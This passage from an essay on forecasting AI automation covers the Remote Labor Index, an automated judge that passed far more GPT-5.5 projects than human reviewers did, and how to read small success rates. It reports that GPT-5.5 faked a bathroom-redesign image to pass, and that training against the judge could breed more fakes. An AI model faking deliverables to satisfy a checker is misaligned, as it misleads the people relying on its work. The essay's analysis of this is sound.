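A new verifier should move forecasts of automation earlier, because developers can train models against it and workers may get a cheaper way to check output. But its verdicts have to match people's on new models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match people's overall pass rate on older models. On the newer GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom,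 which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Training agents to satisfy this judge could easily produce more fakes.

Forecasters should also pay close attention when a success rate rises above zero, because reinforcement learning then has something to reward. Todd admits he was slow to appreciate how much small scores matter. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. But occasional success isn't enough if nobody cares about the task, which is probably why ChatGPT had trouble counting letters for so long.

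If one laboratory makes much more progress than its rivals, the obstacle probably isn't common to all current methods, and the others may be able to follow. The drop in hallucination by Google's models on short questions and Fable 5.2's large lead on the Remote Labor Index are both evidence of this kind. Before drawing that conclusion, forecasters should check that the models had similar tools and budgets. In the July tests, Fable 5 had three times the budget per project of the other models, partly because its tokens cost more.

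Another year of failure should push a forecast back only if developers made a serious attempt during that year, because a year in which nobody worked on the problem is little evidence of how hard it is. If several laboratories had a good training signal, tried models of different sizes, and still saw almost no successes, that would be a strong reason to expect the weakness to last.
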